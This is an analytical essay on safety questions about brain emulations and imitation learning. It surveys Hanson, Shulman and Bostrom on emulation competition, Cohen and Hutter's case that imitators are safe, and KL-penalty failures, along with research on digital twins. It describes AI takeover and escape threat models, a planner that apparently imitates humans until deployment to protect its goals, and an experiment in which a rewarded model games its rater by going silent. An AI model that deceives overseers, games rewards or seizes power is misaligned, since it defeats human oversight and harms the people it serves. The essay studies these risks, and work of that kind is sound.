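Superorganisms would also weigh war differently. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but only by losing 90 percent of its own population in retaliation. Ordinary people would face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism would face a temporary shortage of hardware. Growing back from 10 percent to full strength takes a little over three doublings, so if the survivors could double their hardware every three weeks, they would recover in about ten weeks. A country could ban superorganisms at home, but it might then face a neighbour that had not banned them.

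### Hanson's thousand clans

Hanson, whose economic work Shulman had drawn on, replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that copies of one person would coordinate somewhat more easily, but saw no reason to expect this to reach the scale of a civilisation. Evolution and business both reward coordination, he argued, yet values are much more unified in a single brain than in a family or species, and in a firm than in a nation. He added that agents who agree perfectly about values can still coordinate terribly.

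The usual problems of large firms give some idea why. *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, another post on Hanson's blog, prompted a discussion of employees who pursue their own pay at the firm's expense, employees who cannot see what their small contribution is for, and managers who make senseless rules. Shared loyalty would help with the selfishness but do little about the other two problems, because a copy at the bottom of an organisation of a billion would be as far from the top as any other worker in that position.

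Hanson also argued that Shulman's remedy for drift would have serious drawbacks. When copies adapt to different jobs, it may be hard to merge what they have learned into one mind, and the copy with the best average performance may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already selected strongly for loyalty to small teams, so making people even more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

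Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains without devotion to a group. An emulation could agree before copying that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to keep running, much as farmers have always faced starvation if their land produced too little. The weakness is that the copy may regret the agreement in its last hour, so Hanson's world would need police to enforce it. But it would need police anyway, to stop one person's copies from robbing or enslaving another's.

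A reader of the reply corrected both sides by pointing out that shared values alone would not produce a superorganism. A million copies who all believed that the individual comes first would still refuse to die for one another, because their shared values would be indexical, with each copy putting itself first.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects employers to train an emulation for a job and copy it a million times, and the world economy to double every few weeks. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld summarises the book's implications for values: about a thousand clans would dominate, each consisting of the copies of one highly able person. This seems plausible if scanning stays expensive while copying is cheap, and according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, scanning a human brain will always be a large physical undertaking.

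The typical worker in this world would be an intelligent, conscientious, extroverted person at a peak age of 40 to 50 or more, with little leisure and an income near subsistence. Employers would make most copies for a particular job, and the copies would remember agreeing to it, so they would be less likely to resent their creation, which makes the slave revolt in the thought experiment less likely. Competition would favour those who think a life of nearly all work is worth living, and those who mind little if one of their copies dies. They might come to see the clan rather than the individual as what matters morally.

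It is hard to tell whether such people would be safer for everyone else. Clever and productive people tend to be more cooperative and law-abiding, and 50-year-olds support wars less than young people do. But Hanson also expects poverty to bring back the values of farming societies, including self-sacrifice, religion, respect for authority and less concern about violence towards foreigners, slaves and animals. Oesterheld adds that children may be worth scanning because they adapt more easily. That would favour ruthless countries and psychopathic parents, whose children are more likely to be psychopathic too. He thinks these arguments together should shift anyone's probabilities by single percentage points at most, partly because he expects more regulation than Hanson does.

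Hanson thinks biological humans could live on their investments. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest post for a Scientific American blog network, calls this too optimistic, because emulations much cleverer than their shareholders would probably find a way to take the income.

Shulman and Hanson disagree largely about whether anyone can keep an emulation's values fixed while its skills change. Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that every part of a large mind could share using almost no resources. As far as anybody knows, an emulation has no such file. Its makers copy the whole brain, and the experience that teaches it surgery may also make it callous. Shulman would take a new snapshot after each period of training, but the snapshot would include any change in values that happened during that training. Replacing working copies with fresh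 ones from a snapshot should therefore work well for a police officer who needs a week's training and badly for a scientist who needs twenty years. A government of superorganisms might have police with identical values and scientists who disagree with one another.

Hanson and Shulman also make different assumptions about law. Hanson assumes that courts keep working and that clans trade under them. Shulman doubts that patents and contracts could restrain people with so much to gain from pirating a worker, and no court has authority over rival nations. His argument is stronger for rivalry between countries than between firms. Within a country, the billion copies might act less like one person than the thought experiment suggests.

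### The people most willing to edit themselves

Competition among unaltered copies can only make some people more common than others, but editing could produce minds unlike anybody's. One writer on AI risk has described how an emulation might make itself much more intelligent without understanding its own brain. It would make many copies of itself, change each slightly at random, set them hard problems, keep the best performer and repeat. Each round selects only for performance on the problems, so values can change without anyone noticing. If every round had a 1 percent chance of damaging something important in the person's character, the chance of such damage within 100 rounds would be 63 percent. At 0.1 percent per round, it would still be nearly 10 percent.

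The writer hoped that, before too much had gone wrong, an emulation might become clever enough to improve itself without its values drifting further. It could wait a long time between rounds of improvement so that the latest version could make the next round safer, or it could stop early and design a safe AI instead. But anyone who waited could lose to someone who did not, so everyone with the technology would have to cooperate. The writer therefore preferred a monopoly or heavy regulation.

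The people who got that far might well be the wrong ones, because two selection effects would favour those who take fewer precautions, even before anyone started competing for work. Early scans might fail and leave no brain to go back to, which would put off cautious volunteers. Random editing would produce many psychologically broken copies, so only an emulation that could bear to create and delete them would carry on. One reader suggested starting with brains frozen after death. The writer also saw a smaller effect in the other direction, since enthusiasts for uploading are at present unusually likely to worry about AI. That may change if uploading becomes a way to get rich.

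Hanson doubts that random editing would achieve much, arguing that brains are fragile and that nobody understands them well enough to choose better changes. The writer replied that some people function well with deformed brains, or after surgeons have removed half of the brain, and added that Hanson had not seemed very confident about the point in conversation. These cases show that brains can survive damage, but not that they would benefit from it. If anything, the brain's resilience makes editing less safe, because a copy could lose part of its character and still work normally.

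Testing would slow the process down, because a mind needs time to work on hard problems before anyone can tell whether it has become better at them. Other emulations running at the same speed would therefore have a good chance to see what was happening, but monitors could not easily judge the results. The writer expected partly damaged values to produce a future somewhere between the ideal and extinction. A critic thought the more likely result was a mind that still wanted people around, and still enjoyed power or cruelty, but had lost its compassion. The writer answered that losing a value completely is much worse than giving it a little less weight, which is the difference that mattered for Ana and Ben. Nobody knows which kind of error random editing would tend to cause.

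Selection would then magnify the influence of whoever accepted more edits. In the following example, bold emulations edit themselves freely and make up 1 percent of the population, while the rest are cautious. Every week new copies replace the old ones, and each bold copy leaves slightly more successors than each cautious copy does. If *p* is the bold group's starting share and *s* is its advantage, its share after *n* weeks is

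*p*(1 + *s*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*p*(1 + *s*)<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 − *p*].

| Weeks | 1% advantage | 5% advantage | 20% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 10% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 150 | 4.3% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 6.9% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

With a 5 percent advantage, the bold group becomes the majority in week 95, while with a 1 percent advantage it takes almost nine years. If a willingness to accept deletion tripled output, and output translated directly into copies, a group with that trait would become the majority in five weeks. The size of the whole population doesn't affect these times.

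Boldness would also be risky. If a bad edit wiped out 62 percent of the bold copies every 20 weeks, a 5 percent advantage would disappear. Competition would therefore select against edits that made copies mad or useless, but not against an edit that made them indifferent to other people, provided they worked just as hard.

### Stolen computers and the order of inventions

These models assume that groups compete by working, but groups might also fight. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If a given sum bought twice as much computing every two years, and scanning became possible 20 years after computers were powerful enough, the first owner could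 run about 1,000 copies for what one would have cost at the start of those 20 years. If computers came last, the first emulation would be slow and expensive, and everyone else would have years to adjust. Hanson's blog post *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* also favours speeding up scanning and models of brain cells relative to computing.

With less confidence, Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. A larger first population would presumably include more different people, making it harder for one person's copies to dominate. Hurrying is also risky, because partial emulations might help AI developers before full emulations exist. The Scientific American guest post leans toward holding back until people know whether uploading is a good idea, although it accepts that brain research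 has many other benefits.

In an interview the following year, which the funder Open Philanthropy published as *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley described two ways fighting might start. Someone with a dangerous personality might gain power through emulation, or groups of emulations might have reason to fear each other, attack first and set off an unexpected escalation. At present, a billionaire who leads badly will probably build a bad organisation, while a good manager with little money can sometimes build a powerful one. An emulation could turn money directly into copies that shared its goal, so a thousand times the resources might mean a thousand times the capacity. Hanson's doubts about large organisations apply here, but even a much smaller gain in capacity would give rivals good reason to worry.

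A lot then depends on computer security. Emulations live on processors, so a group that breaks into a rival's computers can replace the rival's copies with its own. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processor time, but they expect it to destabilise relations between countries if processor time is easy to steal. In a forum thread about the paper, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a reader picked out a scenario titled "The Attacker Always Wins". In a world like that, even a peaceful group would take a risk by waiting, and after a few rounds of attacks the survivors would mostly be groups that had attacked early.

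Physical attacks might work too. The guest post points out that if emulations lived in a few enormous cities, as Hanson proposes, a few big bombs could kill nearly all of them. Backups elsewhere would reduce the loss, but would also make a superorganism less afraid of starting a war.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend developing emulation through open science and free software. They think openness would make it safer if the computers can be kept secure, but perhaps more dangerous otherwise. They mention some arguments that security is achievable. Eckersley said in the interview that engineers could build computers with encryption at every level, but that nobody does because such systems are less convenient. This is discouraging, though a civilisation whose citizens could be stolen would have a much stronger reason to accept the inconvenience.

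Their recommendation of open development conflicts with the monopoly that the writer on self-editing preferred. Openness makes it less likely that one group will dominate everyone else, but it also lets more people run reckless experiments on themselves. The case for openness is therefore stronger for people who worry more about tyranny than about accidents.

### Losing what people value without a coup

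Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines competition producing a civilisation that keeps growing more complex and productive while everything people care about disappears. In one scenario, uploads stop doing their own arithmetic because it is cheaper to buy it from a specialised module. They then do the same with language and eventually with decisions about their personal lives. Those who insist on thinking for themselves are less efficient and slowly lose ground. The world could end up full of advanced technology, with no conscious beings to benefit from it. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious but spend their lives on repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Love, jokes, sport and music have disappeared because they no longer help anyone to compete.

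Either scenario could happen through a series of voluntary purchases, without anyone seizing control, and would still count as a catastrophe if the loss was permanent. Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and an interest in such pleasures. Even if these agents survived in undiminished numbers on their own property, he would consider the lost opportunity a disaster if others took almost everything else in the universe.

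Bostrom argues that human desires have not yet caught up with modern conditions, which is why people still enjoy many things that do nothing to increase the number of their descendants. Few men, for example, donate to sperm banks as often as they can, although this would be an excellent way to have more children. Human reproduction is also slow, which has allowed incomes to rise. The number of uploads, by contrast, might double in days, and even a civilisation that expanded in every direction at the speed of light could not keep up with that growth for long.

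He also allows that play and art might survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail. But an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would prove its quality using fewer resources. Some showing off is also worthless in itself, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

Software can easily catch copying errors by checking that a copy is identical before running it. Learning, growth and combinations of new abilities can still change a mind in ways that nobody predicted. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact", in which an upload appoints an unmodified copy of itself to oversee an edit and reverse it if the original would not have wanted the result. This looks like a good precaution against mistakes, but it would not stop people who want to become ruthless, and Bostrom assumes that some living people would gladly give up leisure to multiply faster.

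Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds of the kind people value. In the earlier example, a levy of just under 5 percent on the bold group's new copies would cancel its 5 percent advantage. A small intervention could be enough, but only if it applied everywhere. A country that taxed its most competitive citizens would fall behind one that did not, and might abandon the tax once it saw this coming. This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance, and its rules could be quite limited. He acknowledges that it could also be an oppressive regime that nobody could ever remove.

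Shulman concludes from the same dilemma that people should choose, test and train the earliest emulations carefully, since some group may end up setting the rules. The hope is that a global authority forms before competition has made its members inhuman.

### What the models can establish without data

A trait will take over if it passes reliably from copy to copy, gives a steady advantage, and nothing offsets that advantage. But we cannot learn from any model how much advantage an actual trait gives, how fast an emulation's values drift, or how many edits a brain can tolerate. These factors determine whether the change takes weeks or never happens.

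General reasoning about selection doesn't establish whether the winners will be selfish. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies similar logic to AI systems and argues that strategically selfish individuals are best at propagating. Shulman, however, expects emulations to become so selfless that millions of them would accept deletion. Both could be right, because members of a superorganism might be selfless towards their own clan and merciless towards everyone else. But if thieves could easily copy themselves inside a clan, selection might break it up. The outcome would depend on who controlled the copying.

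The models are most useful for showing that a good original does not guarantee good copies, since one plausible mechanism is enough to show this. They are much less useful as forecasts. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to think that his scenarios are the default, or that they are not.

They also assume that emulations would do most of the world's work. Respondents to the survey in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect emulations soon, and thought they would probably arrive, if at all, in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence. If artificial general intelligence came first, emulations might compete mainly with AI systems that were cheaper to run, and the most productive human might be no more employable than anyone else. A thousand clans would then be unlikely to dominate the economy, but emulations would have an even stronger reason to edit themselves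 to keep up.

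## Theorems and tests on imitating a person

If artificial general intelligence comes before brain emulation, anyone who wants a machine that behaves like a particular person will have to train it on records of what that person says and does. Crude imitation learners like this already exist, so researchers can compare their answers with the person's own as well as prove theorems about them.

### The argument that no human has done it

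In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitation of a human would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A machine that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so they think anyone who predicts disaster should show carefully how the training would fail. They reply to six attempts to do this.

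Two of the six come from Yudkowsky. To predict people very well, a program may have to choose what to compute next. Some part of it might therefore pursue accuracy as a goal and seize the world's resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would need a model of what its choices do. Those choices have only ever affected the computation around it, so the simplest model that fits its experience covers only that computation. The program must know a lot about Earth, which includes the computer it runs on, but a description of Earth covers only the choices the program actually makes. Working out the effects of other choices takes extra theory that the program has never needed.

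Yudkowsky also argues that a program able to imitate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and that a planner would discover the advantages of taking control. The reply is that making a plan doesn't carry it out. A subroutine could work out which emails a person would send to get computers manufactured, but not send them. It would also imitate human planning, which is a bit lazy and doesn't use every available resource.

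David Krueger suggested that a learner might settle on "do this as well as possible" because it is a simpler idea than "do this as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that even very thorough human work looks nothing like conquering the world to guarantee the result. A theory in which people act like people most of the time but like perfect planners in a few contexts would explain the data clumsily. In an earlier online discussion, a defender of the worry called a similar reply very good but was unsure how decisive it was. He pictured a neural network that learns through a mix of sudden general insights and memorised examples, unlike an ideal reasoner that weighs every hypothesis.

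In a short story by Gwern Branwen, a program comes to believe it is the AI in a tale about a machine takeover, and continues the tale. Cohen and Hutter think this would not happen unless someone arranged it. Even then, they argue, the program would be imitating a human author, who can describe a takeover in outline but does not know how to carry one out. The argument is convincing for a takeover but less so for smaller crimes, since many authors could write a working plan for breaking into an office network.

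Christiano's argument is the strangest, and he considers it only possibly correct. A predictor compares many explanations of the behaviour it has seen. In some of them, aliens are broadcasting that behaviour, hoping that someone's predictor will take them seriously so that they can later insert a well-timed "mistake" that serves their own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that the aliens would have to choose at random which world's data to broadcast, and that it is simpler to suppose the data came directly from such a random choice, without any aliens. If the alien explanation were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

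The last argument adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training might produce a planner that has its own goals and imitates people perfectly until deployment, to keep training from changing those goals. Cohen and Hutter object that the planner would first have to believe that it persists from one training step to the next, and nothing in its task gives it a reason to. They also argue that another part of the network would do the imitating, while the planner only approved the output. Approving the output requires no planning, so further training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument is inconclusive because it depends on how engineers build the network.

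In all six stories, a machine fails to imitate a person. Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to doubt these stories, but a machine that imitates a person perfectly could also be dangerous because the person would be dangerous in the same situation.

### People who never had the chance

When Grilo (2024) posted an earlier version of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but found the reasoning weak. He argued that no human has gained total control over humanity because no human has ever been able to, so the lack of such a case is no evidence of what people would choose if they could.

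Statistical reasoning supports him. If 3,000 people had each had a real chance to take over the world and none had taken it, we could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a thousand such people would. But nobody has had that chance, so we can't use the record to put any limit on that fraction. A faithful imitator running as a million copies, each a thousand times faster than the original person, would be in a position that person had never been in. Both the imitator and its makers would have to guess what the person would do there.

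Vasco Grilo replied that few people want that much power. Someone who received $10 million would sensibly invest it, and would have little desire to take risks to turn it into $10 trillion. A good imitator would likewise stop accumulating power long before it could threaten anyone. People also tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator would not gain it suddenly.

Barnett answered that people gain power gradually because they can't do it any faster. He accepted that most people value extra wealth less as they get richer, which would discourage a good imitator from taking very large risks. But he would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people would take $10 trillion without others' broad consent, provided they could keep and spend it. Neither of them had data on this.

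They agreed that most people would not choose extinction. Grilo pointed out that people often want power because they want praise, and a ruler who killed everyone would have nobody left to praise them. This is a fair point about extinction, but a ruler who wants praise could still keep billions of people alive and permanently subjugated.

Barnett thought imitators were safe because they would probably not have godlike powers, but he also thought it unwise to rely on their weakness in the long run. Speed and copying remove some of that weakness, even if every decision remains perfectly human. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing something monstrous. A million copies running at a thousand times human speed would live a billion subjective years in each calendar year. If they decided independently, they would do about a thousand monstrous things in that time.

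The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want most of humanity dead, and named jihadist terrorists and radical environmentalists among others. An imitator of one of them would be dangerous because it was accurate. Grilo thought such groups would never train the most powerful models, since Google's Gemini had cost $630 million to develop. He also doubted that most people who call for fewer humans would kill anyone. His cost argument depends on each new person needing a new model. The digital twins described below need only a few hours of someone's answers and a general model that a company has already paid for, so cost is a much weaker barrier than he supposed. However, copying a terrorist's opinions would not by itself give a group access to the most capable model or remove the safeguards set by the model's owner.

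### A theorem about unlikely events

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that acts only when it is fairly sure the person might do the same. Most earlier theorems assumed that the world restarts after a mistake, like a driving program that gets a new car after each crash. This one covers a single continuous life with no second chances. The imitator works like this:

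1. It starts with a list of candidate models of the person and gives each a weight. Whenever it sees the person make a choice, it adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps the leading ones. A candidate counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number that the programmers choose.
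3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives to that action. It takes the action with that probability.
4. If the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 100 percent. With the remaining probability, it hands the decision to the real person.

In an invented example, an office worker can sign a document honestly or forge a colleague's signature, and three leading candidates have equal weight.

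| | Signs honestly | Forges |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| Candidate B | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Candidate C | 95% | 5% |
| What the imitator does by itself | 95% | 0.0001% |

The imitator hands the decision to the worker about 5 percent of the time. If candidate A is correct, the total chance of forgery is 1.05 in a million, compared with 1 in a million if the worker made every decision. An ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages the candidates, would forge 1.7 percent of the time.

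Small excesses like this can accumulate over a lifetime, because each odd action may lead to a situation that the person would never have been in. The main theorem limits the total. Let *B* be any bad event within the first *t* steps, and let *p* be its probability if the person acts the whole time. Let *A* be the number of available actions and *w* the starting weight of the correct model. Then define

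*s* = *A*α<sup>−3</sup>(24/*w* + 12) and *x* = *t*<sup>2</sup>*s* / 27*p*.

With the imitator in charge, the probability that *B* happens while the correct model stays among the leading candidates throughout is at most

*t*<sup>2</sup>*s* / [log *x* − 3 log log(1 + *x*<sup>1/3</sup>)]<sup>3</sup>.

The theorem assumes that the list of candidates includes an exactly correct model of the person. It also assumes "fairness", which means that the world and the person respond to an action the same way whoever chose it. A separate theorem shows that the correct model stays among the leading candidates with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. To bound the total chance of *B*, we must therefore add α/*w* to the first theorem's bound.

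As *p* approaches zero, so does the bound, but extremely slowly. With two actions, a starting weight of one half and an α of 0.05, *s* is 960,000. The bound for a single step is then below 100 percent only if *p* is below about 10<sup>−43</sup>. For a thousand steps, *p* must be below about 10<sup>−4284</sup>. We could not estimate the probability of any event in a person's life that finely. The theorem therefore shows that an imitator can keep rare events rare in principle, but it does not provide a usable safety margin. The rule of taking the lowest probability does much better for a single step. As long as the correct model is among the leading candidates, the rule can at most double the chance of any action, and then only if the imitator hands over almost every decision.

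A simulation by Cohen and colleagues also did far better than the formulas guarantee. In it, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the pattern of suggestions is clearly wrong. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it handed an average of about 487 decisions per run to the agent, and no client left. But the candidates included the correct model by design, and the agent chose only between combinations of four yes-or-no features.

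Nobody has an exactly correct model of a real person to put on the list. If candidate A were missing from the example, the imitator would forge about 0.1 percent of the time, a thousand times as often as the worker. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and hope that an approximately correct model would be enough, but have not proved it.

Even with a perfect list, the theorem gives little protection if the person is likely to do the bad thing, because *p* is the chance that they would. If candidate C were correct, the imitator would at first forge only about 0.25 percent of the time, but as it learned, its rate would approach the worker's 5 percent. An imitator of a tyrant could likewise behave like a tyrant without violating the theorem.

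Nobody knows *p* for a person given enormous power. It refers to what the person would do in the imitator's place, so Barnett's objection applies in full. Fairness is also doubtful in this case, since people would treat a machine that they could copy, restart or delete differently from an office worker. A person also has to answer the imitator's queries. A fast imitator would wait a very long time, by its own clock, for each reply, so its owners would be tempted to let it guess.

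### What happens when the imitator also earns rewards

Companies rarely stop at imitation, because they want systems that outperform the people they learned from. They commonly train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for departing from what the original model would have done. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can fail even if the people who produced the data would never misbehave.

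The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Roughly, this measures how much evidence an observer watching the rewarded system would expect to gather that it was not the original imitator. If the imitator perfectly reproduced the person, the penalty would work well, because it would be infinite for any action the person would never take. But a learned imitator is uncertain about the person. The averaging imitator in the forgery example gives forgery a 1.7 percent chance when the true figure is one in a million. A system rewarded for forging can exploit that uncertainty.

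New situations make the problem much worse. Suppose the imitator considers every possible computer program as a model of the person, giving shorter programs more weight. For every model that fits the data, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs, then does whatever earns the most reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer than the first. The data cannot rule it out, because the event has never happened. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it still has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A rewarded system could wait for the event, incur a one-off penalty of about 20 bits for the switch, and then pursue reward with almost no further penalty.

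More data on the person helps surprisingly little, because the limit on the penalty depends on how complicated the next new event is, not directly on how much data the imitator has seen. Simple new events keep occurring. If a copy of a person is given unprecedented power, the new event could be the moment it first has that power.

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained a system to play a teacher talking to a student, with the unmodified model playing the student. The teacher scored higher when an automatic rater judged the student's replies to be more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored half marks. The teacher had a fixed allowance of KL divergence for the whole conversation, and it used most of this early on to switch to silence. The student then tended to say nothing as well, so the teacher repeatedly received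 half marks. With the larger of two allowances, the teacher also dropped the blank lines between turns, which made room for more empty replies.

The smaller allowance was 10 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit). This allowance limits the system to behaviour the original model would produce at least about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student's "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's to the rewarded model's about 85 percent of the time at the smaller allowance and 89 percent at the larger one.

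The experiment confirms only part of the theory. A silent teacher is far less harmful than a coup, and although silence happened to be a simple behaviour, the experiment did not show that high-reward behaviour is simple in general. The theorem also concerns an idealised learner that nobody can build. Still, the teacher relied on something the imitator had failed to rule out, which is how the theory predicts the protection would fail.

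Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty against the cautious imitator of 2022 instead. If the correct model of the person is among the imitator's leading candidates, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a system that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the person. They sum up the change as moving from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. A system that sometimes has to stop and consult a human would also be less attractive to an employer than one that doesn't.

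### How closely language models copy particular people

The most accessible copies of individuals are "digital twins", language models that are given a person's answers and respond as that person would. They usually run on models that companies have trained for reward as well as prediction, so they are not the pure imitators that Cohen and Hutter defend. But they show how much of a person a machine can recover without a brain scan.

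Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. Participants also filled in surveys, took part in five experiments and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did it all again, which showed how consistently people answer the same questions. The revised study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for its main twins. The results below are for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family.

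| Basis for predicting a person's answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details such as age, gender and race | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

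Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, which here gives 92 percent. Always guessing the most common answer would score 75 percent on that measure without any knowledge of the individual. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency a twin closes. The best twins without special training closed about two-thirds of it, which is real progress in copying opinions. The twins also predicted people's scores on a personality questionnaire well, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.73 from demographics and 0.95 when people took the test twice.

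The economic games are closer to moral choices. Players decided how much money to share with a stranger, whether to trust someone and repay trust, and whether to cooperate when they could gain by refusing. The interviews and surveys didn't help predict these decisions. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographics alone, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. A detailed account of someone's life was apparently enough to predict what they would say about society, but not how they would treat a stranger when money was at stake. The twins also tended more than real people to choose whatever would earn the most money.

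In *Twin-2K-500*, a team at Columbia University (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) published the answers of over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The team used each person's answers to make a language-model twin, then tested the twins on questions it had held back. The twins scored 72 percent for accuracy, which is 88 percent of the score people achieved in repeating their own answers. But the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in humans, and the held-back questions came from well-known studies that the language model might have read about.

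Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They scored accuracy by how far a twin's answer fell from the person's, as a fraction of the scale. Twins with all 500 answers scored 0.748, twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the language model with no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so most of the apparent accuracy came from the scoring method and general knowledge of people.

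For each question, Peng and colleagues measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The correlation averaged only about 0.20, so on average a twin's answers accounted for about 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied too little and relied on stereotypes. These results come from one way of building twins, and a better model or an interview might improve them. But Park and colleagues used a very recent model with both interviews and surveys, and still saw no improvement in the games.

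Two papers from 2026 apply more demanding tests. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* examines 12 experiments from the Columbia dataset, including ones on sunk costs and anchoring, and distinguishes matching the average effect from matching each person's answers. If a change of wording raises the average answer by ten points among both people and their twins, the twins have captured the average effect but may still be wrong about who gave which answer. The average might satisfy a pollster, but someone who wants a copy of one trusted person needs that person's own answers to match. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tests whether the items on a personality questionnaire relate to the underlying traits in the same way for twins as for people. If they don't, a twin and its human could get the same score for agreeableness without having the same disposition.

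The difference between averages and individuals matters especially for moral judgment. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. But a program that predicted the average rating for every person would score perfectly on this test, and it could not identify which of two people was more forgiving. Despite such results, the paper disputes that these models simulate human psychology.

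Judging an act is also different from doing it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents models with someone who witnesses wrongdoing and has to decide whether to report it, varying the seriousness of the offence and how close the witness is to the offender. The models answer separately what would be right, what people would do and what the models themselves would decide. A faithful copy of a particular person would have to match that person's likely behaviour, including when she knows she ought to report her brother and doesn't. The study's questions are about people in general, so they don't test whether a model can do this for a particular person.

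None of these experiments put a twin in charge of anything or offered it a serious temptation. To be fairly confident that a twin would betray someone less than once in a thousand times, its makers would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. They could run those tests overnight by restarting the twin each time, but they could not check whether the person would have done the same, because the person would remember the earlier tests.

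## What experiments and surveys show about how people differ and what power does

Nobody has tested how a digital twin responds to a serious temptation, but since the 1980s economists have tested people with small ones, in experiments where one person controls money that someone else also wants. Pollsters and psychologists have used surveys to measure generosity, vengefulness and callousness in far more people than could take part in a laboratory experiment.

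These experiments and surveys bear on whether the danger comes from a minority of people or from what power does to nearly anyone, a question the thought experiment about a billion copies left open. Choosing carefully whom to emulate would help much more if the danger comes from a minority.

### How generous people are

In a dictator game, the experimenter gives one player some money, and that player decides how much to give to a stranger, who cannot refuse it or retaliate. Engel (2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred such experiments in *Dictator games*. The dictators gave away about 28 percent on average, but they varied widely. Just over a third gave nothing, about a sixth gave half, and roughly one in twenty gave everything.

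Small changes in procedure change these figures a lot. Giving falls by about half when even the experimenters cannot tell who gave what. In one experiment, telling players the stranger's family name raised the average gift from 18 to 27 percent. In another, where the dictators could identify the recipients and learn something about them, the average rose to 52 percent, and about 40 percent of the dictators gave away more than half. This is a bit worrying for emulations, because if one ran a thousand times faster than everybody else, most humans would probably seem at least as remote to it as an anonymous stranger in the next room.

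The usual game also limits how badly anyone can behave, because the meanest thing a dictator can do is keep all the money. Some versions let the dictator take the other player's money too. Engel reported that this option made no significant difference. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and found most of it robust, but they concluded that people give significantly less when they could also take. A likely reason is that giving nothing feels stingy when it is the worst option, but fairly decent when taking is also possible. An emulation with decisive power could always take, so results from the standard game probably overstate how generous it would be.

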